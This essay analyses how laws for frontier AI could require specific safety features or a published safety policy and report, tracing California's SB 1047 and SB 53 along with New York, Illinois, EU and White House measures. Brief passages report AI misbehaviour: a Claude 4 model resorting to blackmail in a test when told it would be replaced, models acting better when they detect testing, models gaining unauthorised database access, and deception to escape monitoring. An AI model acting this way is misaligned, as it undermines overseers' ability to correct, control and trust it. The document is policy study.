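# Should frontier AI law require specific safety features, or a safety policy and a report?

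## What a rule for frontier AI can require

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have written rules for these companies because they fear that the systems could contribute to disasters.

A legislature can pass a feature mandate, which requires every developer to build in a particular safety feature (a technical safeguard such as a way to shut a model down). It can instead require each developer to publish and follow a safety policy explaining how the company will assess and limit severe risks, and to issue a safety report with each new model on what the company tested and found. Or it can leave the design to the developer and bring in outside evaluators, who are independent of the company, to test its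 models or audit its practices. Some proposals of that kind add an approval gate, a point in training or release that the developer may not pass until it meets a stated condition or an authority agrees.

### The systems and the risks

A statute needs a more precise threshold than "most capable", and legislators have mostly used the amount of computation spent on training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The European Union's default threshold is ten times lower. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill from July of that year, explains that progress has come mostly from spending more resources on training, so the leading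 models at any moment are generally the ones that needed the most computation. Training computation is a rough proxy for capability, and the analysis quotes expert advice to treat it as a first filter at most.

SB 53 concerns single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It does not cover bias, deepfakes or lost jobs. A model might cause such an incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by evading the control of its developer or user. It might also, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

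The committee's staff gathered some of the evidence available to legislators in mid-2025. In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students tested whether chatbots could help people without specialist training obtain pandemic pathogens, and they had four candidate pathogens within an hour. On loss of control, the staff cited a test in which Anthropic gave one of its Claude 4 models information that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model resorted to blackmail. The staff acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about rogue or deceptive AI, partly because there was still little evidence.

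Regulators start out knowing less about a frontier model than its developer does. The developer chooses the training data, runs the tests, holds the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) and can use a new model internally before anyone outside sees it. In 2025 the public learned from the companies' own disclosures that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed Google's early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks, and that OpenAI's models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. An expert working group convened by California's governor compared the situation with the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. *Leashes, not guardrails*, a 2025 article by the law professor Coglianese and the computer scientist Crum, likewise warns that regulators can be less well informed than AI developers.

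This gap affects the choice of rule because officials have to know which safety features work in order to mandate them. If they require a safety plan instead, they can rely on the company's knowledge, but they still have to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. The working group also thought that developers alone could not fully understand the risks of what they were building.

### Four kinds of rule

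*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a 2018 US National Academies study of safety rules for pipelines, offshore drilling and similar industries, classifies rules in two ways that are also useful for frontier AI. A rule can govern means, requiring a firm to do or install a specific thing, or ends, requiring it to reach or avoid a specific result. A rule can also be narrow, aimed at one contributor to a problem, or broad, aimed at the whole problem. American car regulation uses both narrow and broad rules. The federal road-safety agency has hundreds of separate standards, each dealing with one factor in crashes, such as lighting, braking or occupant protection. For fuel economy, it sets a fleet-wide average and lets manufacturers decide weight and engine size.

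A feature mandate requires firms to use a specific means of reducing risk. The committee's examples include installing a particular type of valve and building a pipeline from a specified grade of steel. Inspectors can easily check compliance, but firms have little room to adopt better methods as they emerge, and the required device may be only indirectly connected to the harm that prompted the rule.

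A performance standard requires a firm to achieve a narrow result but lets it choose the method. For example, an electrical component must pass a test for shock resistance, or a building's occupants must be able to get out within a set time. These standards work less well when the result is hard to measure, because the regulator then depends on monitoring or modelling that may be expensive or unreliable.

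Management-based regulation governs broad means by requiring a firm to look for its own risks, plan against them, carry out the plan, document what it did and revise the plan at intervals. Laws that require a safety policy are of this type. Such rules suit problems whose outcomes nobody can measure directly, and a regulator may find them easier to write than a long list of required devices. The committee saw the regulator as the weak point, since an agency may lack the expertise to review each firm's plan and how the firm carries it out.

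Liability and general duties target broad outcomes and let firms choose how to achieve them. American employers must keep their workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, and offshore operators face financial consequences for oil spills. But a firm may give little weight to an accident it believes will never happen, and bankruptcy limits what it can be made to pay. The committee thought that relying only on penalties after the event might be unacceptable where the harm could be catastrophic.

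Loose labels obscure these distinctions. Some people call management rules "performance-based", a mislabelling that comes up in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), a commentary on the study. Others contrast flexible management rules with "prescriptive" ones, but management rules are prescriptive too, because a company must do the planning even if it has found another way to be safe. In AI policy the popular word is "guardrails", which Coglianese and Crum equate with the narrow kinds of rule, whether those govern means or ends.

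Disclosure's place on the map depends on its purpose. The National Academies put it among narrow means when it is meant to inform someone, such as a consumer, and among broad means when it is meant to make the firm face its own part in the problem. A safety report could serve either purpose. The committee left outside testing and approval off the map because it treated permits, licences, inspections and audits as ways of enforcing a rule. That view is helpful because a legislature can attach an audit or an approval requirement to a mandated feature, a test or a plan.

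### One safeguard, five rules

The differences are easier to see with a single safeguard, a developer's ability to shut its own model down. The wordings below are illustrative.

| Form of rule | Means or ends | How it might read | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature mandate | Narrow means | Before training begins, the developer must have a working way to stop the model. | The mechanism exists and reaches the training run and every copy the developer controls. |
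| Performance standard | Narrow ends | In an annual drill, every copy the developer controls must stop within ten minutes. | The time on the clock, and whether any copy kept running. |
| Duty to plan | Broad means | The developer must work out when a shutdown would be necessary, write a procedure, assign staff to it, follow it and revise it. | The analysis, the written procedure, the staff's training, and what they did in past incidents. |
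| Duty to disclose | Narrow or broad means | The developer must publish whether it can shut the model down. | The statement exists and is true. An honest "no" complies. |
| Liability | Broad ends | A developer that fails to take reasonable care must pay for severe harm that its model causes. | Nothing in advance. After the harm, a court asks whether a careful developer would have been able to stop the model, and would have done so. |

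California legislators have drafted provisions close to every row except the timed drill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would have required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a covered model. A covered model was generally one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. A full shutdown meant halting the training, the model itself if the developer controlled it, and all derivatives the developer controlled, such as copies with some further training.

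This clause was a fairly loose feature mandate. It required a capability but left the mechanism open, which made it close to a performance standard. It fell short of one because its only measure of success was the word "promptly", and an inspector would have had to decide whether that meant seconds or days.

The same bill also required developers to plan for using this safeguard. Each developer's written protocol had to describe in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown, and a developer carrying one out had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters also had to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer was buying enough computing to train a covered model.

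The shutdown mandate deliberately excluded copies outside the developer's control, a gap that inspections would not have closed. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of an earlier draft, staff assured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

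In July 2025, committee amendments to SB 53 brought back the shutdown clause in a much weaker form. Large developers would have had to state in their published protocols whether they could promptly shut down the copies they owned and controlled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that, unlike SB 1047, the amended bill would require developers to disclose whether they had this capability but would not require them to have it.

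The text that the California Legislature enacted in September 2025 does not mention shutdown. It replaced the July clause with a requirement that large developers describe how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A developer with no means of shutting its model down would have violated SB 1047. Under the July draft it would only have had to disclose this, and under the enacted law it does not have to mention it. However, large developers must comply with their own published policies, so a company that promises a shutdown capability faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it breaks the promise.

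### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Shutdown was a small part of SB 1047. Under the California Legislature's text, developers also had to protect their models against theft and misuse before training began, including by sophisticated attackers such as state-backed hackers. Also before training, they had to adopt a safety and security protocol specific enough for a third party to tell whether they were following it. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", a category much like SB 53's, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

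The bill's oversight was heavy compared with what followed. From 2026, an independent auditor would have examined each developer every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General, who could have sued over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' protocols. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

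Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He objected that it took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and to keep pace with the technology.

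None of these complaints singles out the shutdown clause, and only the call for adaptability is very relevant to feature mandates in general. Newsom wrote in the same message that safety protocols must be adopted, that "proactive guardrails should be implemented", and that California should not wait for a catastrophe. The veto is weak evidence that he rejected prescriptive AI rules in general, though people sometimes read it that way. A year later he signed a law that dropped the features of SB 1047 he had barely mentioned but kept the one he had criticised most sharply, the selection of models by computing power. That law reserved its strictest duties for developers with large revenues.

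After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its June 2025 report emphasized transparency, incident reporting and outside assessment. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on those recommendations and made a published safety policy its main requirement. Assembly committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Bloomberg Law (*California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025) that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols", will make them public, and will then have to follow them.

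Her committee strengthened the bill in July, adding the shutdown disclosure and, from 2030, independent audits. Industry groups objected, and most of the later changes favored them. A second staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of 11 September, listed the concessions. The bill no longer required audits, its maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and its disclosure duties were simpler. The staff did not mention the shutdown clause by name. The Senate gave final approval two days later by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

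### Choosing safeguard by safeguard

SB 1047 mixed mandates with policy and reporting duties, so its contrast with SB 53 is not simply one between two kinds of law. In a single chapter, it included a mandated feature, a duty to plan, published documents, an outside audit and a broad prohibition on unreasonable risk. Its named safeguards also differed in how strictly they were defined. The shutdown capability was compulsory, whereas for cybersecurity a developer had to provide "reasonable" protections appropriate to the risk, which leaves the content of the duty to judgement.

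Such mixtures are normal. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* (2018) reports that safety regulators for pipelines or offshore oil in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Norway all combine the four types. The National Academies also found that rules requiring a management system tend to come with narrower rules for particular sources of danger, and that the management system is partly meant to catch dangers the regulator does not know about.

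A frontier AI law could use different kinds of rules for different safeguards. Legislators might require a shutdown capability outright, since a developer either has one or does not. For the security of model weights, they might set a test in which hired attackers try to steal them. For the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons, they might require only a plan and a report if they doubted that anyone yet knew the right safeguard. Each choice depends on what the regulator knows about the cause of the danger and whether an inspector can measure the result.

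## The case for requiring a safety policy and a report

Officials who know too little to name the right safeguards can still make developers explain and justify their own. The argument for a law of that kind has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody has yet worked out the best ways to stop a frontier model from contributing to a disaster. Finding them is a research problem.
2. Developers hold most of the knowledge that does exist, because they build the models and run the tests.
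3. AI systems differ widely and change quickly, so a safeguard that suits one model may not suit another, or next year's version of the same one.
4. A mistaken rule does damage. It diverts engineers from better protection, and once it is law it is hard to remove.
5. Companies do not have enough reason to manage catastrophic risks well if the law leaves them alone.
6. The law should therefore make each developer think the risks through, publish its reasoning, act on it and report the results, without specifying the safeguards.

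Ignorance alone would be a reason to pass no law, so the case for requiring a policy and a report depends on the claim about weak incentives. The claim that nobody knows the answer is also in some tension with the claim that developers know most, but the argument requires only the weaker claim that developers are more likely than officials to find out.

### Anthropic's letters on SB 1047

Anthropic (2024) made nearly all of this case in a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the California Assembly's Appropriations Committee. The company opposed SB 1047 as written and offered to support it if legislators made a long list of changes. But it thought models would probably be able to cause catastrophic harm in the near future, through misuse or by acting autonomously, and it did not believe the private sector had adequate incentives to manage the risk.

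Anthropic's main evidence was its own experience. Less than a year earlier, it had adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it tests each generation of models for dangerous capabilities and strengthens its safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the policy, yet the first product launch under it exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic described such policies as "wet clay" and warned that prescriptive rules could lock the industry into poor practices. If a company's own staff could not foresee how their policy would work in one launch, officials writing rules for the whole industry would probably do worse. The bill at that point would have created a Frontier Model Division to define standards, and Anthropic objected that the division would have a vague mandate and no firsthand experience of building frontier models.

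This is one company's account of one policy, and the company stood to gain from lighter regulation. But the account is more believable because the company was admitting that its own safety plan had been unclear.

Anthropic proposed that anyone developing a model that cost more than $100 million to train should have to publish a safety policy, but that the state should not dictate or enforce its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act against a developer that failed to publish or carry out its policy or made materially false statements about it, and against an imminent catastrophic risk to public safety. After a catastrophe (mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage), the quality of the policy would help decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose policy fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe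 would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

Critics objected that these changes would remove the bill's main means of preventing a disaster, the state's power to sue over an inadequate plan before anyone was harmed. They also thought that if dangerous models were only a few years away, a government that waited for best practice to settle before building an agency would not have one in time. Anthropic also complained about having to describe tests precisely enough for outsiders to repeat them, which seems only half right. A developer cannot list every test before a training run that lasts months, but a company that cannot write down a test will have trouble repeating it consistently.

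By late August legislators had adopted many of the changes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei argued that regulation was urgent because serious misuse might be possible within one to three years, but that methods of reducing the risk were changing too fast to write into law. He favoured "very adaptable" regulation, which could mean outside auditors, incentives that do not prescribe specific behaviour, or a requirement that each company have a safety process of its own design.

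Amodei added two qualifications. He thought prescriptive rules might make more sense once best practice was better established, as in aerospace and car manufacturing, perhaps in as little as two or three years. That meant August 2026 at the earliest, so Anthropic's argument against prescription was always temporary. He also warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak practices "while facing only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". He wanted a harder incentive as well, such as stronger liability, insurance rules, or private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes.

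### The variety of AI systems

Coglianese and Crum observe that technical specifications, which generalise across products, work when those products form a fairly stable class and cause known problems for reasonably well-understood reasons. They think AI meets none of these conditions. Systems differ in their purposes, neural network architecture and training data, and changes to the training settings can greatly alter performance. A single general-purpose model may draft text, write code and do research. The harms are just as varied, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep a catalogue of more than 1,000 AI risks.

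One of their examples is a rule that bans developers from using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate through data that correlates with race, such as zip codes, and a strict ban might even stop developers from finding and correcting the bias.

Coglianese and Crum would rely mainly on management-based regulation instead. A company's duties might include red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Their example is a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but could not identify her, and the human supervisor was allegedly watching television. Coglianese and Crum suggest that if a regulator or outside auditor had needed to review the company's safety plan, they might have asked for more testing at night. Nobody can know whether they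 would have, but the example shows how reviewing a plan could catch a hazard that no rulemaker had written a test for.

They also accept that some specific rules make sense. An AI-assisted braking system should pass the same test as any other brakes. A regulation might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks for instructions for self-harm. These rules would add to the duty to manage risk, which would still cover everything the rules didn't specify.

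Their article covers uses of AI as different as film recommendations, cancer screening and self-driving cars, but a frontier law covers a few companies that build broadly similar models, and it addresses a short list of catastrophic harms. A rule about protecting model weights from theft would have to deal with far less variety than a rule about bias in all AI. For frontier models, the argument therefore has to rest on how many things one model can do and how quickly the technology changes. Both make it hard to write a test for dangerous behaviour, but they matter less for a safeguard that works in much the same way whatever the model is doing.

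### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents the conclusions of the working group that Newsom convened after the veto. It takes no position on any particular bill. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state relies on developers' expertise about their own models and arranges for independent people to check the developers' claims.

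The working group started from an "evidence dilemma", an idea taken from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts on thin evidence may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but one that waits may leave society unprepared, especially if capabilities jump suddenly. The working group therefore proposed starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to publish safety practices, access for outside researchers, and incident reports. On this view, a safety report is worth requiring even if writing it never changes the developer's behaviour, because legislators will know more when they write the next law.

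Developers could have disclosed more. The working group cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they told the public. They averaged 47 percent on the risks of their models, 31 percent on the measures they took against those risks, and 15 percent on the effects of their models after release.

The group insisted that publication is not enough. Besides tobacco, it discussed the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. The group concluded that independent assessment could have given policymakers better evidence earlier. It therefore recommended third-party evaluation, legal protection for the evaluators, and whistleblower protections. It also noted that AI models can often detect when they are being tested. An honest safety report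 may therefore understate the danger, because the model behaved better in the test than it would in use.

Anthropic worried that an early rule would lock in a bad practice, but the working group used the internet's history to warn that a bad practice can also survive because nobody acts early. The internet's early designers built it for a small community that trusted its members, and security weaknesses from that period persisted for decades. In 1988 a student at Cornell University released a self-copying program that compromised between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines within a day, and even then governments dealt with individual incidents instead of the underlying design. Bad practices can become locked in with or without an early rule, so the risk of lock-in alone does not settle whether to mandate a safeguard.

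The group also praised some prescriptive rules, including building codes, which it called "extremely prescriptive", and compulsory seat belts. It said that technology can thrive under rules that are specific for a particular reason. Its report is good support for publication as a first step, but not for the view that governments should never require a feature.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) returned to the dilemma a year after SB 53 became law. They write that some hypothetical risks are now documented. Models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and have gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They still defend a law that mainly gathers evidence, but only as a first step. They want California to become better able to evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough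 information about serious incidents.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned much of this thinking into law. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

The law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It calls a developer "large" if the company and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, but smaller ones must still publish basic information about their models, report serious incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights.

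Each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety policy, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. The policy must describe how the company:

- takes account of national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
- sets thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests against them;
- chooses safeguards in response, and reviews whether they are adequate before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company;
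- uses outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight;
- makes sure that its own staff carry out the policy, and decides when to update it.

The Legislature set no standard that these approaches must meet. A developer that protects its weights badly but describes that protection accurately has probably complied. The developer must review its policy at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why.

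Every covered developer must publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, giving basic facts such as what the model is for and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its policy. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed. Most of these duties apply at release. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out the safety procedures that SB 1047 would have required before training.

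Some risks arise before developers release a model to the public. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include injury or death that results from stolen weights or from losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring also counts, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed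 to provoke it.

Developers may not retaliate against employees who work on the risk of such incidents for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

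Large developers can face civil penalties if they fail to publish a required document or report an incident, make a false statement, or break their own policy. Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

The result looks much like what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, with one large gap.

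| | Anthropic's proposal, July 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the policy | The company decides. | The company decides, but must address a list of topics. |
| Penalties before any harm | For having no policy, not following it, or lying about it, and for an imminent catastrophic risk. | For not publishing or not following the policy, for false statements, and for unreported incidents. |
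| Liability after a catastrophe | Depends partly on the quality of the policy. | Nothing new. Ordinary tort law still applies. |
| New regulator | None. | None. An existing emergency office receives the reports. |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days. | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. |
| Protected whistleblowing | About false statements or breaches of the policy. | About violations, or a serious danger to the public. |

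Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and contrasted its disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It argued that, without a legal duty, competition would give companies a growing reason to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A rule that binds every large developer removes the competitive advantage of cutting back. Anthropic also thought the bill should go further by requiring developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards and by letting regulators update the rules. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General write regulations. In the final version, the Department of Technology only makes recommendations to the Legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

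Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law does much more to secure trust than verification. It points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and will have to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

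### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other legislators have taken the same basic approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on published safety policies and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report that compares those three laws, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

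New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was amended to bring it closer to SB 53 and now has much the same structure. It gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeated violation. It takes effect in January 2027.

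Illinois went further on verification with Senate Bill 315. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, reports that the bill requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices every year and that it passed the legislature with broad support. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, writes that no other American jurisdiction has such a requirement, and that the three state laws look like an intentionally coordinated set. An annual audit fills the most obvious gap in SB 53, because an auditor must check what a company does even if no employee complains, though the company still chooses its own safeguards.

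The European Union asks more of developers but makes less of it public. Its AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets them by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company must decide in advance how much risk it will accept and why, and it may go ahead with a model only if the risk falls within that limit. This is a kind of approval gate, although the company sets the limit and judges whether it has met it.

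The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation of most such models before release, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Its security section comes closer to a feature mandate because it lists particular measures for protecting a model's weights, though a company may use others that achieve the same objective. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

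The EU's rules give officials more information than California's do, but they give the public less. Developers send their full policies and model reports to the Commission's AI Office and have to publish only summaries, where those are necessary. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

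### The Joint Commitment

The US federal government has so far chosen a voluntary version. On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia at the White House, and the companies signed what most coverage calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses Trump's name for it, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

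Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. The companies promise internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they act as intended. They will give the staff who oversee those controls enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They will accept independent assessment, and a committee of the board will review reports on how the controls are working. The signatories announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the agreement was a start and would not be the only thing the companies ever did.

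In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the commitment as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Duball quotes the opposite view from Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harms.

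The Commitment provides for outside audits and a board committee, which SB 53 lacks, but a company that ignores the Commitment breaks no law. If a large developer wrote the same promises into the policy it publishes under SB 53, California's Attorney General could penalise it for breaking them. Neither document requires a company to do that.

### Liability after a catastrophe

Anthropic called liability the core of its July 2024 proposal. It gave the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts rightly do not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent the attack. An AI developer, however, can in principle train a model to refuse to take part in destruction. Anthropic inferred that developers have a duty to look for potentially catastrophic uses of their models and to take reasonable measures against them. A published policy would record what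 each company thought reasonable care required. Companies that doubted the risk could spend nothing on it, but they could be held liable if harm followed.

The idea works well for harms that a company can pay for. It works badly for larger ones, because no court can collect more than the company has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 2,000. Society should buy it, since the expected saving is $500 million. But a company that could pay at most $20 billion in damages saves itself only $10 million on average, so it does better financially by skipping the safeguard. The sum changes only for a company with more than $100 billion to lose:

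*expected saving to the company = reduction in probability × the smaller of the harm and what the company can pay*

Some developers belong to corporations worth far more than $100 billion, so the objection is weaker for them than for a start-up. But market value is a poor guide to what victims could recover, because most of it reflects expected future profits, and those expectations would collapse along with the company's reputation. After the worst outcomes, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, there might be no functioning court and nobody left to sue.

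Another difficulty is that a court would ask whether the company's policy fell short of best practices or relevant standards, but the proposal left the policy to the company because nobody had established best practices. Anthropic expected them to emerge as companies published their policies and learned from experience, so a court could eventually compare one developer with its rivals. That comparison would not help much if all of them were careless in the same way. Judges and juries also have no special knowledge of AI, and one of Anthropic's complaints about the proposed agency was that it would lack such knowledge too.

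Defenders reply that liability was never supposed to work alone, because Anthropic also wanted compulsory publication, penalties for dishonesty and a power to act against imminent danger. They add that a large developer could pay for damage worth $500 million or $1 billion, and that if disasters of that size come first, they may change the industry's behaviour before anything worse happens. They can also point out that enforcement before harm prevents nothing if officials enforce the wrong measures. Anthropic suggested regulating insurance as one way to create a stronger incentive, and Bommasani and colleagues thought that encouraging insurance might lead markets to give public safety more weight.

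Insurance is the best of these replies, since an insurer charges for risk every year and can refuse to cover a reckless client, but it does not solve the problem of extreme harm. An insurer's funds are limited too, and a policy capped at $10 billion gives it no reason to care whether a loss is $10 billion or $1 trillion. Smaller disasters may not come first, as hoped, especially if capabilities jump suddenly, which the working group worried about. For the largest harms, the law would have to penalise dangerous conduct before anything goes wrong, as safety inspectors do in other industries. Someone would then have to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough, and letting companies write their own policies only postpones that judgement.

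California did not adopt this part of the proposal. SB 53 creates no new liability for a catastrophe, so developers face its modest penalties, public opinion and any liability that courts impose under existing law. The law provides the transparency in the standard that Amodei set in August 2024, but lacks most of the stronger incentive.

Some cases are now reaching the ordinary courts. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer-crime law and argue that OpenAI is not excused because its system acted autonomously. Anthropic's IPO prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots. A company that cannot predict what it would owe, or under which law, has little basis for deciding how much to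 spend on avoiding the harm.

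## The case for requiring specific safety features

If the law specifies a safeguard, or a result that every model must achieve, developers no longer have to guess how much protection a court would expect. Their rivals must pay for the same protection, and inspectors can check for it before anyone is hurt. Supporters of mandates add that companies should not write the standards that bind them, and that demanding rules can lead companies to do safety research they otherwise wouldn't. The best-known proposals mostly set required results, and few supporters want a statute that only lists devices.

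### Behavioural red lines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants the law to ban certain behaviour by AI systems and require developers to show, before release, that their systems will not engage in it. He proposed this in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). The behaviours he called unacceptable included self-replication, breaking into other computers, giving guidance on biological or chemical weapons, and defaming real people. A provider would have to take any system that did one of these things off the market immediately, and might be fined.

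Russell lists prohibitions because he doubts that anyone can define safety for a general-purpose system. According to China Daily, he told reporters that such a system can go wrong in too many ways, but that people can still write down some things they definitely do not want it to do. He wants AI regulated like aircraft, medicines and nuclear power, where the provider must show that a product meets stated criteria before selling it. He told the senators "so be it" if an AI company cannot do that.

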